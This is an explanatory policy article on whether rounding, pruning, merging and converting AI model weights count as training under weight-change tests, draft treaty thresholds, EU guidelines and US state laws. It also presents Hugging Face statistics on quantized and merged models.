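# Changing AI model weights without training: quantization, pruning, merging and the definition of a training run

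## Model weights, training runs and the weight-change test

A weight-change test counts a process as training an AI model if it leaves the model with different stored weights. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in a neural network that determine its behaviour. A law or treaty that limits AI training has to define it, and a change in weights is a natural criterion because training changes them and ordinary use does not. But developers also routinely round weights to save memory, delete some of them, average the weights of several models, or add the difference between two models' weights to a third. These operations can take minutes, and few people in the field would call them training, so a weight-change test has to specify whether they count.

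### Weights and gradient steps

A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Inference means using a finished model this way. Large models have billions of weights, but a model with four can show the principle. It multiplies each of four input numbers by its own weight and adds up the results. With weights (0.8, 0.1, 1.4, −0.3) and inputs (1, 2, 1, 1), the output is 0.8 + 0.2 + 1.4 − 0.3 = 2.1. If the correct answer is 2.6, the output is 0.5 too low.

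A gradient step adjusts the weights slightly in a direction, found with calculus, that reduces the error. With half the squared error as the measure, the gradient for each weight is the error times the input that the weight multiplies, so here it is −0.5 × (1, 2, 1, 1) = (−0.5, −1, −0.5, −0.5). The step subtracts a small fraction of the gradient, here a tenth, from the weights, which become (0.85, 0.20, 1.45, −0.25). The output rises to 2.45, and the error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.15. In a network with many layers, backpropagation computes the gradient from the output backwards, and a training run repeats the step many thousands of times on fresh data.

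*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role cloud companies could play in AI regulation, divides a model's life into design, training, enhancement and deployment. The training stage, in which the model learns from a very large dataset, is usually called pre-training. Enhancement includes fine-tuning, which refines the trained model on a smaller dataset, sometimes using rewards instead of examples. Both stages normally consist of gradient steps. Deployment is inference, which does not change the weights.

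### Counting the arithmetic

Rules on training often measure its size in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the count of arithmetic steps. The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens in training. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models scale, explains the factor of 6. Running the model forwards takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token (one multiplication and one addition, as in the four-weight model), and the backward pass that finds the gradient takes about twice as much again. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, comes to about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

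*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the same formula for fine-tuning as for pre-training, counting only active parameters, those used to process a given token. For reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers and learns from their scores, the paper adds one forward pass to generate the answers and another through a reference model, which raises the factor to about 10.

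Editing weights directly takes very little compute compared with training. Averaging two models of 70 billion weights each takes one addition and one halving per weight, or 140 billion operations, while training one such model on a single token takes 420 billion. A compute threshold therefore would not catch the averaging, however interesting the resulting model may be, but comparing the weights before and after shows the change.

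### Fingerprinting a weights file

An inspector can make that comparison without seeing the weights. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the common standard SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of the file flips roughly half the bits of the hash. The function's design also makes it infeasible to construct two files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash. A developer can therefore keep a model secret but hand over its hash, which can be used later to check whether the model has changed.

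A hash shows only whether two sets of weights are identical. If one weight in a billion changes in its last decimal place, the new hash is as different from the old one as an unrelated model's hash would be, so comparing hashes doesn't show how far the weights moved or why.

Inference leaves the weights fixed, so one hash can cover many inferences. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes its model once at startup and relies on that value for every later inference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also notes that a hash can be reused, but it points to a case in which this could mislead. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, developers freeze the original weights and train a small additional set, called an adapter, that is used alongside them. An inspector who hashed only the base file would find it unchanged throughout that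 training. Inspectors can avoid this problem by hashing every number the model uses when it runs. The startup hash in *Trusted Model Environment* covers both the adapter and the base.

### Why verifiers look at weights

Another way to detect training is to monitor the chips instead of the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguishes training from inference using physical readings that the chips already supply, without slowing them down. Earlier classifiers of this general kind did well in the laboratory. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites one that distinguished AI workloads of ten different architectures with 95% accuracy, but adds that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A determined owner can also distort the readings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International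 Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a state could disguise how hard its chips are working by training less efficiently, at an extra cost of perhaps 20%, which it could afford. Checking whether a weight file has changed is more objective than interpreting chip readings.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the best-known scheme for using weights as evidence, which predates all of these. The firmware of AI chips, their built-in control software, would interrupt work at random moments, copy whatever part of a model's weights the chip holds, and log a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in decoy weights. Every gradient step changes the weights, so a snapshot taken at any point in a run reflects all the training up to then.

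The owner keeps a transcript of each training run that records the data in order, the settings, and weights saved at intervals. Inspectors later choose chips at random, read the logged hashes, and require a transcript for each hash showing the training that produced the hashed weights. They check the transcript by rerunning short segments of the training in a facility that both sides trust. The recomputed weights only have to be close to the recorded ones, because hardware noise causes small differences even when the same training is repeated faithfully.

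Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run, assuming one snapshot per chip every ten days. For an owner of 100,000 chips, a run the size of GPT-3 would take about 24,300 samples a year. A projected run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 400 times larger, would take 60 samples a year. The scheme therefore suits the largest runs, and Shavit put small-scale training and the fine-tuning of existing models outside its scope. Other researchers had already found ways to fool earlier versions of the transcript check, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a later system for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. It similarly uses hashes of intermediate states and recomputes whichever blocks the customer picks.

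Shavit's scheme uses weights to identify a training run rather than to define one, but operations that change weights without training would still cause problems for it. Shavit suggests that inspectors could snapshot models during inference too. If a company trained a model, rounded its weights and served the rounded version, the snapshot would match nothing in the transcript, even though the company had hidden nothing. The scheme also requires every run to start from random weights that a known generator produced from a short seed. This is meant to stop owners from passing off one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last left off. A model that starts as the average of two others cannot meet this requirement, so the protocol would need some way to declare the averaging as a separate step.

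Scher and Thiergart come closer to a weight-change test. One of the mechanisms they list is watching for "modification of weights in memory" to tell training from other work. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take under three years to develop, but add that it is unclear how anyone would implement it or how reliable it would be. They also propose matching a model's hash at the end of training, at evaluation and in deployment, but expect efficiency optimizations to be difficult to fit into such an audit trail. Rounding a model before deployment is one such optimization.

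The same problem would arise under the sample rules for an agreement between rival states in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Developers would commit cryptographically to every saved version of a model and deploy only models on an approved list. Cankaya reasonably considers total training FLOP too coarse a measure to verify such rules, but a list that identifies models by hash would need a new entry for every rounded copy.

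### Three readings of the test

"The weights have changed" can mean several things in a rule, and the differences matter more than the phrase suggests.

Under the *any-change reading*, a process is training if the stored weights differ at all before and after it. This is the version that can be checked by comparing hashes, without judging the process's purpose or method. It covers every edit to the weights, including trivial ones.

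The *optimization reading* is narrower and counts a process as training only if it arrives at the new weights by optimizing against data or a score. This is closer to what engineers mean by "training", and *Article II* of a draft treaty on superintelligence builds its definition of a training run around the verb "optimizes". The process doesn't have to use backpropagation, since someone who makes random changes to a model and keeps those that score well is also optimizing. Under this reading, comparing the weight files from before and after is no longer enough to establish whether training took place, because an inspector also has to know how the weights were changed.

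The *capability reading* counts a process as training only if the model can afterwards do something it could not do before, or do it appreciably better. This reading is the closest to the reason for having a rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes a hypothetical halt on dangerous models, which would forbid producing a new model with "higher performance and a suspect training history". That combines a test of capability with a test of process. But capability has to be measured, and an evaluation covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test. A huge training run that failed would also not count as training.

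Training can be read narrowly as optimization or as adding capability, and neither reading includes every case covered by the other. A failed run optimizes the weights without adding capability, and some edits may add capability without optimization.

### Five operations on four weights

Four kinds of operation come up repeatedly in discussions of the test. Quantization rounds weights to a smaller set of values so that they take fewer bits to store. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. Merging computes one model's weights from those of several models. Format conversion rewrites a model's weights in a different number format or file layout.

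The four-weight model can undergo the first three. Merging requires a second model, so let one have weights (0.6, 0.5, 1.2, 0.1), which give an output of 2.9, or 0.3 too high. Merging can also use a task vector, which is a model's fine-tuned weights minus its original weights. Suppose someone has fine-tuned the original four weights to (0.8, 0.3, 1.4, −0.2) and published only the difference, (0, 0.2, 0, 0.1). With the earlier gradient step, that makes five operations, all of which change the hash.

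| Operation | New weights | Output (correct: 2.6) | Any change | Optimization | Added capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round to multiples of 0.5 | (1.0, 0, 1.5, −0.5) | 2.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Zero the smallest weight | (0.8, 0, 1.4, −0.3) | 1.9 | Yes | No | No |
| Average with the second model | (0.7, 0.3, 1.3, −0.1) | 2.5 | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Add the task vector | (0.8, 0.3, 1.4, −0.2) | 2.6 | Yes | Not in the addition itself | Yes, over the original |
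| Take one gradient step | (0.85, 0.20, 1.45, −0.25) | 2.45 | Yes | Yes | Too little to measure in a real model |

Simple rounding and zeroing are easy to classify. Each makes the answer slightly worse and uses no data, so they count as training only under the any-change reading. But many practical methods run sample text through the model to decide how to round, and the optimization reading begins to apply to those.

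The average is more surprising. One parent's answer was 0.5 too low and the other's was 0.3 too high, so the errors partly cancelled and the merged model's answer is only 0.1 too low, closer than either parent's. A better answer to one question is hardly a capability, and real networks are not simple sums, but the example shows that a merged model's quality need not fall between that of its parents. Under the optimization reading, a single average does not count as a training run, but trying fifty different mixtures and keeping the one with the best score would, even though each mixture is also just an average.

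Whether adding the task vector counts as a training run depends on whether the rule covers earlier steps. The operation is four additions and uses no data, yet it reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, because the optimization happened when someone made the vector. If the optimization reading covers only the addition itself, the addition doesn't count as training. If it also covers how the inputs were made, the addition counts, but so does the plain average, since both parents of any useful merge are products of training. The capability reading is similarly ambiguous about its baseline, because the new model improves on the original but not on the fine-tuned version.

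Anyone would call the gradient step training, yet the capability reading has trouble classifying it that way. In this example it cut the error by more than two thirds, but in a large model no evaluation could detect the effect of one step among many thousands. The capability reading therefore has to apply to whole runs. Otherwise a developer could present a run as a series of steps, none of which counts as training.

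### Format conversion

Converting a model to another number format can change its weights even if nobody intends to. Computers store most weights as binary fractions of limited length, and formats differ in how many digits they keep. The second weight of the toy model, 0.1, has no exact binary form. It becomes 0.0999755859375 in the 16-bit format float16 and 0.10009765625 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in AI. A developer who converts a model from 32 bits to either format, perhaps only because a chip or program requires it, rounds nearly all its weights. Under the any-change reading, this conversion counts as training.

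Verification tools do this as well. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system for proving that a provider ran the model it promised. Before committing to a model with 70 billion weights, the system converts each weight to an eight-byte integer, for a total of about 560 gigabytes. The resulting proof covers the integer version, which is not numerically identical to the 16-bit model a company might be serving.

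Converting weights from 16 bits to 32 preserves every value exactly but produces a different file with a different hash. Saving the same values in a different order also changes the hash. Inspectors can avoid these false alarms by hashing the values themselves, in an agreed order and format, instead of the file. If a conversion has rounded any values, the hashes will still differ.

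## Two written rules: a draft treaty on superintelligence and the European Commission's guidelines

Two published rules are detailed enough to test against these operations. One is a draft treaty, which no state has signed, that would ban large training runs worldwide. The other is the European Commission's guidance on an EU law already in force. Neither counts every change of weights as training. The draft treaty follows the optimization reading and adds limits on compute. The Commission is concerned with capability but mostly estimates it from compute.

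### What the draft treaty counts as a training run

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text and commentary. A slightly different version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

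Both versions of the draft treaty use the same words to define a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". The examples in *Article II* of the website version include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses, such as the size of each gradient step.

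Like the optimization reading generally, this definition excludes plain rounding and averaging in fixed proportions but covers trying fifty mixtures and keeping the best. Fifty trials may not be a "large-scale" search, but that phrase appears only in an example, and the general wording sets no minimum size. The definition also covers evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well, because the drafters wrote it to include search as well as gradients.

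Quantization guided by sample text, known as calibration data, is harder to classify. The software chooses rounded weights that keep the model's outputs on that text close to the original's. On a literal reading of the definition, this is optimizing parameters by a search or learning method. The definition makes no exception for methods that aim only to minimize the loss from rounding.

One definition in Article II does depend on whether a model's weights change. The article defines "methods used to create frontier models" broadly, from architectures to data curation, but excludes methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model", such as prompting. Merging does change the parameters, so a merging technique could count as a method used to create frontier models even though a merge with fixed proportions is not a training run.

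This second definition may be more useful for merging. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training, partly because they worry about innovations that would get much more out of fine-tuning or inference compute. A merging recipe that produced important new abilities using a few hundred billion operations would be an extreme case of this, and limits on the size of training runs would not stop it.

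### The limits on compute

The definition has little effect without its thresholds. Under Article IV, states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. They would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency, the ISIA, before starting them. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need neither a report nor approval.

By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a developer training a 70-billion-parameter model would reach the reporting threshold at about 24 billion tokens and the general ban at about 2.4 trillion. The post-training ban would begin at about 240 billion tokens.

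A report would have to include all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and the state would have to give the agency supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not answer within 30 days, although the agency could extend that deadline. The agency could also ask for saved versions of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. It could authorize exceptions, by a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council, for activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. These exceptions depend on the purpose of the training, so exemptions for particular transformations of the weights, such as rounding, would need a different design.

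Post-training means any training run that follows a model's pre-training, and the drafters add that all training on a model created before the treaty counts as post-training. Without that addition, a company could train an existing model on trillions of new tokens and call this a continuation of pre-training, which has a higher limit. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would let it stay in use but would prohibit any further training run above 10²³ FLOP, about a fortieth of its original training compute.

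These thresholds are high enough that, in most of the doubtful cases, it doesn't matter whether the change counts as training. Suppose someone quantizes a 70-billion-parameter model using 250,000 tokens of calibration text. Running the text through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a total of 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Finding the best rounding takes some more, but the total would have to be almost 300,000 times larger to reach 10²² FLOP. Even if a court decided that calibrated quantization was training, nobody would have to report it.

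However, the thresholds probably allow more than the drafters intended. A search over 1,000 mixtures of two such models, with each mixture tested on 1,000 questions of 500 tokens, would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This search meets the definition of a training run but uses less than a hundredth of the compute at which a report is required. Evolution strategies have no backward pass, so a developer using them could run about 71 billion tokens through the model before reaching the threshold, three times as many as with gradient steps.

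Merging also weakens the limits on larger runs. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, ten teams each post-train a copy with 9 × 10²² FLOP, and someone adds the ten task vectors to the original model. No step breaks a limit, but the merged model has received 9 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training, nine times what the treaty allows in one run, and its total of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is above the threshold for the general ban. How much of each team's work survives the addition depends on the merging method.

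A developer could attempt something similar without merging, by post-training one model ten times in a row. Article IV has no rule for adding up successive runs, although an inspector could reasonably call ten consecutive runs on the same model a single run. That would be harder to argue if different teams in different countries did the runs. Since all ten exceed 10²² FLOP, the agency would know about them and could ask for the resulting models. If the teams kept each run just under 10²² FLOP, the agency would receive no reports.

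It is also unclear how the post-training rule applies to a merged model. If models that predate the treaty are merged after it takes effect, a developer might claim that the result is a new AI with no pre-training, so the first run on it could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP. The better reading is that the parent models' pre-training counts as the merged model's own, so the lower limit applies. The drafters could settle this by adding one sentence that treats a model computed from older models as having existed for as long as they have.

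### Where the two versions of the draft differ

The website version defines its terms in Article II and sets the numerical limits in Article IV. Scher and colleagues move the limits into Article II as three named thresholds: the Strict Threshold (10²⁴ FLOP), the Strict Post-training Threshold (10²³ FLOP) and the Monitored Threshold (10²² FLOP). They describe these limits as best guesses that need further study. They also rename the agency the Coalition Technical Body and put it under a council that initially consists of the United States and China.

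The substantive change is a whitelist of approved AI techniques. Runs above the Monitored Threshold may use only techniques on the list, and inspectors could check this during permitted runs. This gives the authorities some control over merging when it is part of a large run. For example, a developer could merge saved versions of a model halfway through such a run only if merging were on the list. A separate merge done after all training has finished would still not be a training run, so the whitelist would not apply to it.

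### The European Commission's guidelines

The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties, including safety evaluations and incident reports, apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

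The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these terms. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

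The tests in the guidelines date from July 2025, and the European Commission's published answers to questions still contained them unchanged in April 2026. EU governments gave final approval to a simplification of the AI Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission's summary of its original proposal mentions later deadlines, less paperwork and more centralized oversight, but no new way of counting training compute.

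### Who changed the weights

The Commission's answer depends first on who made the change. It names quantization, the merging of weights and distillation (training one model to imitate another) as techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. It therefore treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as work on the same model. A company that quantizes, prunes or merges its own versions of a model has not legally made a new one. The Commission says in its answers to questions that a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant modifications is currently hard to define, and that this broad approach gives companies legal certainty.

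Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the compute threshold for new models applies only to downstream actors. Oddly, this means the original provider could double a model's training compute and rename it, and it would still be the same model. If the original came out before 2 August 2025, the provider has until August 2027 to comply, and the same deadline can apply to the new release. The duty to assess systemic risks, where it applies, continues throughout the model's life.

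The guidelines do not cover the case where a provider merges two of its own models from separate large pre-training runs. By the Commission's reasoning, the merged model belongs to two lifecycles because it comes from both runs.

When another person or company modifies the model, they become the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because capability is hard to measure, the Commission adds an indicative criterion, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

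Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Ordinary further training usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a modifier exceeds the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat modifiers of small and large models equally.

Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. A modifier who becomes a provider only has to document the modification and the new data, unless the original has systemic risk. In that case, the extra duties for systemic-risk models also apply to the modified model.

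For DeepSeek-R1, the Commission's threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13 times the level at which the draft treaty bans post-training. Rounding, pruning and calibrated quantization use far less compute than that. The Commission says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and its guidelines describe the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

### Counting the compute of a merged model

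The guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For determining whether a model has systemic risk, it means the cumulative compute, in which providers should include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The wording about parameter updates measures how much arithmetic went into changing the weights, not how far the weights moved. A merge takes very little arithmetic, so by that measure alone it would count for almost nothing.

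The Commission deals with this for merged models in paragraph 121. If a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, or by starting from existing weights, the compute that trained those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total. Under this rule, the child model in the treaty example would start with a total of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would close the gap that merging opens if it included this rule and applied its limits to the cumulative total.

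The Commission does not say how to count the compute of a base model that the parents of a merged model share. Suppose that a base model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and two developers each fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10²³. If the base counts once, the average of the two fine-tuned models has a total of 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. If each parent's compute counts in full, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The 30% margin of error that the Commission allows in estimates is too small to cover the difference. Counting the base once is surely right, because the Act refers to the amount of computation used for training and the base training ran only once. The question will come up often, since parents commonly share a base, as those of the merged model DeepSeek-R1T Chimera do.

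The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train parent models when models are merged, but paragraph 122 lets providers leave it out for distillation. A developer who merges a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP into another must count all of that compute and so crosses the threshold. If the developer instead uses the large model to write training text for a small one, the count includes the compute used to train the small model and, unless the text is public, to generate the text, but not the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This could favour distillation even where the two methods transfer similar abilities. The distinction is at least easy to apply, because a merged model contains numbers computed directly from its parents' weights and a distilled one does not.

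Two other provisions bear on the search for a good mixture. The same paragraph excludes "purely diagnostic processes", such as evaluations, that do not improve the model. But when a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants the compute for all 100 included, because the ten could not have been selected without them. Testing fifty mixtures and keeping one is much closer to the second case. Although the tests are a form of evaluation, their scores determine the final weights, so their compute should count.

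The one-third criterion is hard to apply when an outside developer merges models. If the developer averages model A with an unrelated model B that took as much compute to train, the averaging itself uses negligible compute. If only the averaging counts, the developer is not a provider. But if B's training is part of the compute "used for the modification", the modification used as much compute as the original, three times the threshold. Paragraph 121 does not settle this, since it concerns cumulative compute, the measure for systemic risk. The narrower reading fits the words better and keeps hobbyists from becoming providers by accident. Under that reading, however, no merge will ever meet the compute criterion, so the Commission would have to show a significant change in the model itself.

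The two rules also treat numerical precision differently. The draft treaty uses the higher of the total number of operations and their 16-bit equivalent, while the Commission counts all operations equally. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10²³ operations at 32 bits counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ under the draft, which exceeds the ban threshold, but as 6 × 10²³ under the guidelines. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic does not reduce the count under either rule.

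### Both rules applied to six operations

The table covers changes made by someone other than the original provider. The compute column shows what each change would add to a cumulative total that already includes the original model's training.

| Operation | Training run under the draft treaty? | Compute to add under the guidelines | Does the modifier become a provider in the EU? | What the texts leave open |
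|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | No | Practically none | No | Nothing important |
| Calibrated quantization | Arguably yes, but far below 10²² FLOP | Very little | No | Whether preserving a model's outputs counts as optimizing it |
| Pruning | No if by weight size; arguably yes if data guides it | Very little, plus any retraining | Only if retraining is very large or capabilities change significantly | Whether choosing what to delete is a search |
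| Merging with hand-set proportions | No | The other parents' training | Unclear | Whether a shared ancestor counts twice; whether other parents count towards the one-third criterion |
| Merging with searched proportions | Yes, but usually below 10²² FLOP | The other parents' training and probably the search | Unclear | The same two points, and whether scoring mixtures is evaluation |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Probably all the compute for scoring changes | Above one third of the original compute, or if capabilities change significantly | Whether scoring changes is evaluation |

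Neither rule burdens people who compress models. The draft treaty avoids this with a threshold, and the Commission's guidelines with a threshold and a test of significance. Nearly all the difficulties with the two rules involve merging, where the compute that matters was used to train the parent models and the merge itself takes almost none.

### Two American states

California's 2025 law SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. The law does not define "material". Rounding the weights would hardly qualify, but a merge that gave a model new abilities probably would. The law counts the computing used for the modification, and a merge uses very little unless the other parent model's training is included.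 The Commission's guidelines have a paragraph on merged weights that settles this for cumulative compute, but California's law has no equivalent.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That version also covered some models distilled from frontier models, while the Commission's count largely leaves distillation open as a way to stay under its threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

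## How many quantized and merged models exist: the Hugging Face record

A literal weight-change test would require a report, or at least a ruling, each time somebody rounded or averaged model weights. The best public evidence of how often that happens comes from the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face and the main place where developers publish models for anyone to download. For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) retrieved 2,556,240 model records from the Hub on 3 February 2026. They could link 750,495 of these to other models, and discarding faulty links left a network of 685,139 models. They sorted the derivatives in this network, meaning models made from earlier models, into four types.

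| Type | Models | Share of labelled derivatives | Does the parent's own weight file change? | Normally made with gradient steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | 41% | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned | 243,502 | 37% | Yes | Yes |
| Quantized | 124,908 | 19% | Yes | No |
| Merged | 14,455 | 2% | Yes | No |

Quantized and merged models together number 139,363, which is 21% of the labelled derivatives and about 5% of all the records.

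Adapters are the largest type, and an inspector who hashed only the parent's file would miss them. Applied that way to this network, the test would flag 382,865 models, including 139,363 (more than a third) that were only quantized or merged, and would miss more than half of the models that somebody had trained. Hashing the adapters as well would catch the missed models, but the test would still flag the 139,363 quantized and merged ones.

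The published categories, including the 61,386 models that Wei and colleagues call base models, add up to 714,428, which is 29,289 more than the network contains. They also count 29,286 models that have both a parent and children. Because the two figures are so close, the base category very probably includes every model that has children, which would count models in the middle of a chain twice. If so, the four types of derivative do not overlap and the 21% is arithmetically correct, though how well it describes the Hub depends on the labels.

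### Where the labels come from

Uploaders mostly describe a model's ancestry themselves. A model's record on the Hub has a list of tags, one of which can name the parent model and the relation to it, such as "finetune" or "quantized". Wei and colleagues read these tags first and, for models without them, looked for a parent's name in adapter configurations and in the model card, the page where a developer describes the model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for only 67% of the 1.86 million models they examined. They also found that documentation gets shorter and relies more on templates from one generation to the next.

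About 1.8 million of the February records, or roughly 71%, had no usable link to any other model. Many of these must be models trained from scratch, often very small ones, but any derivatives among them are missing from the table, so all four counts are minimums. The effect on the 21% is less clear because it depends on which uploaders leave out the tags. The software that makes adapters usually records the parent's name in a configuration file, so an adapter can be traced even if its uploader wrote nothing. Quantizing a model leaves no comparable record unless the conversion tool or the uploader adds one, so the true share of quantized models may well be higher than the table shows.

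Figures for GGUF support this. GGUF is a file format for running models, usually quantized ones, on ordinary computers. In *Local AI is having its moment!*, a post from around May 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted 176,000 public GGUF models and up to 9,200 new ones a month. Even if every quantized model in the February network was a GGUF file, four months of growth at that rate would have raised the total to only about 162,000. Some of the missing models may have another label, because a developer can publish a fine-tuned model in GGUF alone, and others probably have no parent listed.

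Wrong or ambiguous labels affect which type a model is counted under. Wei and colleagues illustrate merging with Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, whose parents are an image encoder and a language model. This model joins two different networks so that one feeds the other, whereas regulators would have in mind the averaging of weights. Developers also normally train such a combination afterwards. The label may only reflect that the model has more than one parent. A GGUF conversion of Arcee AI's SuperNova-Medius has the tag "merge" on Hugging Face, but its relation to its parent is listed as "quantized", so it would be included in a count of merge tags but not in a count of merge relations. None of the four types identifies models whose safeguards someone has removed.

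The number of derivatives counted for a single model family depends heavily on definitions. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen family of open models, claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. Hugging Face's own figure that month, which Constellation Research quotes, was 151,448.

Few uploaders now have a reason to lie in their tags about how a model was made. They would have one if a rule required filings for fine-tuning but not for quantization, because they could avoid filing by changing one word in a tag. Laufer and colleagues found something similar with licences, which tend to become more permissive over successive generations of models, sometimes departing from the original model's terms. Comparing the weights can expose some false tags, but if a regulator relied on tags alone, they would become less reliable as evidence.

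### Growth during 2026

Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026) covers the months after Wei and colleagues collected their data. The number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in seven months, or about 2,500 a day, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of that report. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the company's autumn report, gives a total of more than 3 million by the end of November.

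According to the summer report, the Hub held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Qwen's own developers had published 54 of them, and outsiders made the other 28,477, or 99.8%. Under the European Commission's approach, a provider's changes to its own model do not create a new one. That principle would cover only the developers' 54 conversions. Whether any of the others created a new model would depend on whether the outsider's modification was significant.

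In the same report, repositories that list GGUF as their software library grew by 464% in seven months, against 16% for Transformers, the library that most developers use to run models in their original format. The number of GGUF models cannot have grown nearly as fast, because at Delangue's rates it would have risen by less than half between January and the end of July. Most of the 464% increase probably came from people or programs starting to fill in the library field, so it is a poor basis for a forecast of filings.

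### Downloads and chains of derivatives

According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of these models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. A count of records is therefore a poor guide to which kinds of derivative people rely on.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured that directly with Hugging Face's internal download logs. Because the Hub's metadata often omits how developers made a model, the researchers paid annotators to investigate 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads. Quantized models took 12.2% of the downloads in this sample in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before. Models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the method behind adapters, took 8.8%. Merged models took 1.3%, down from 3.8% in 2023. Merging is a small part of the public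 record by either measure. This suggests regulators would have relatively few merges to deal with, but the figures don't show what a single merge might produce.

Longpre and colleagues also report that three intermediaries, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. These groups mainly repackage other developers' models, largely through operations that would count as training under a weight-change test.

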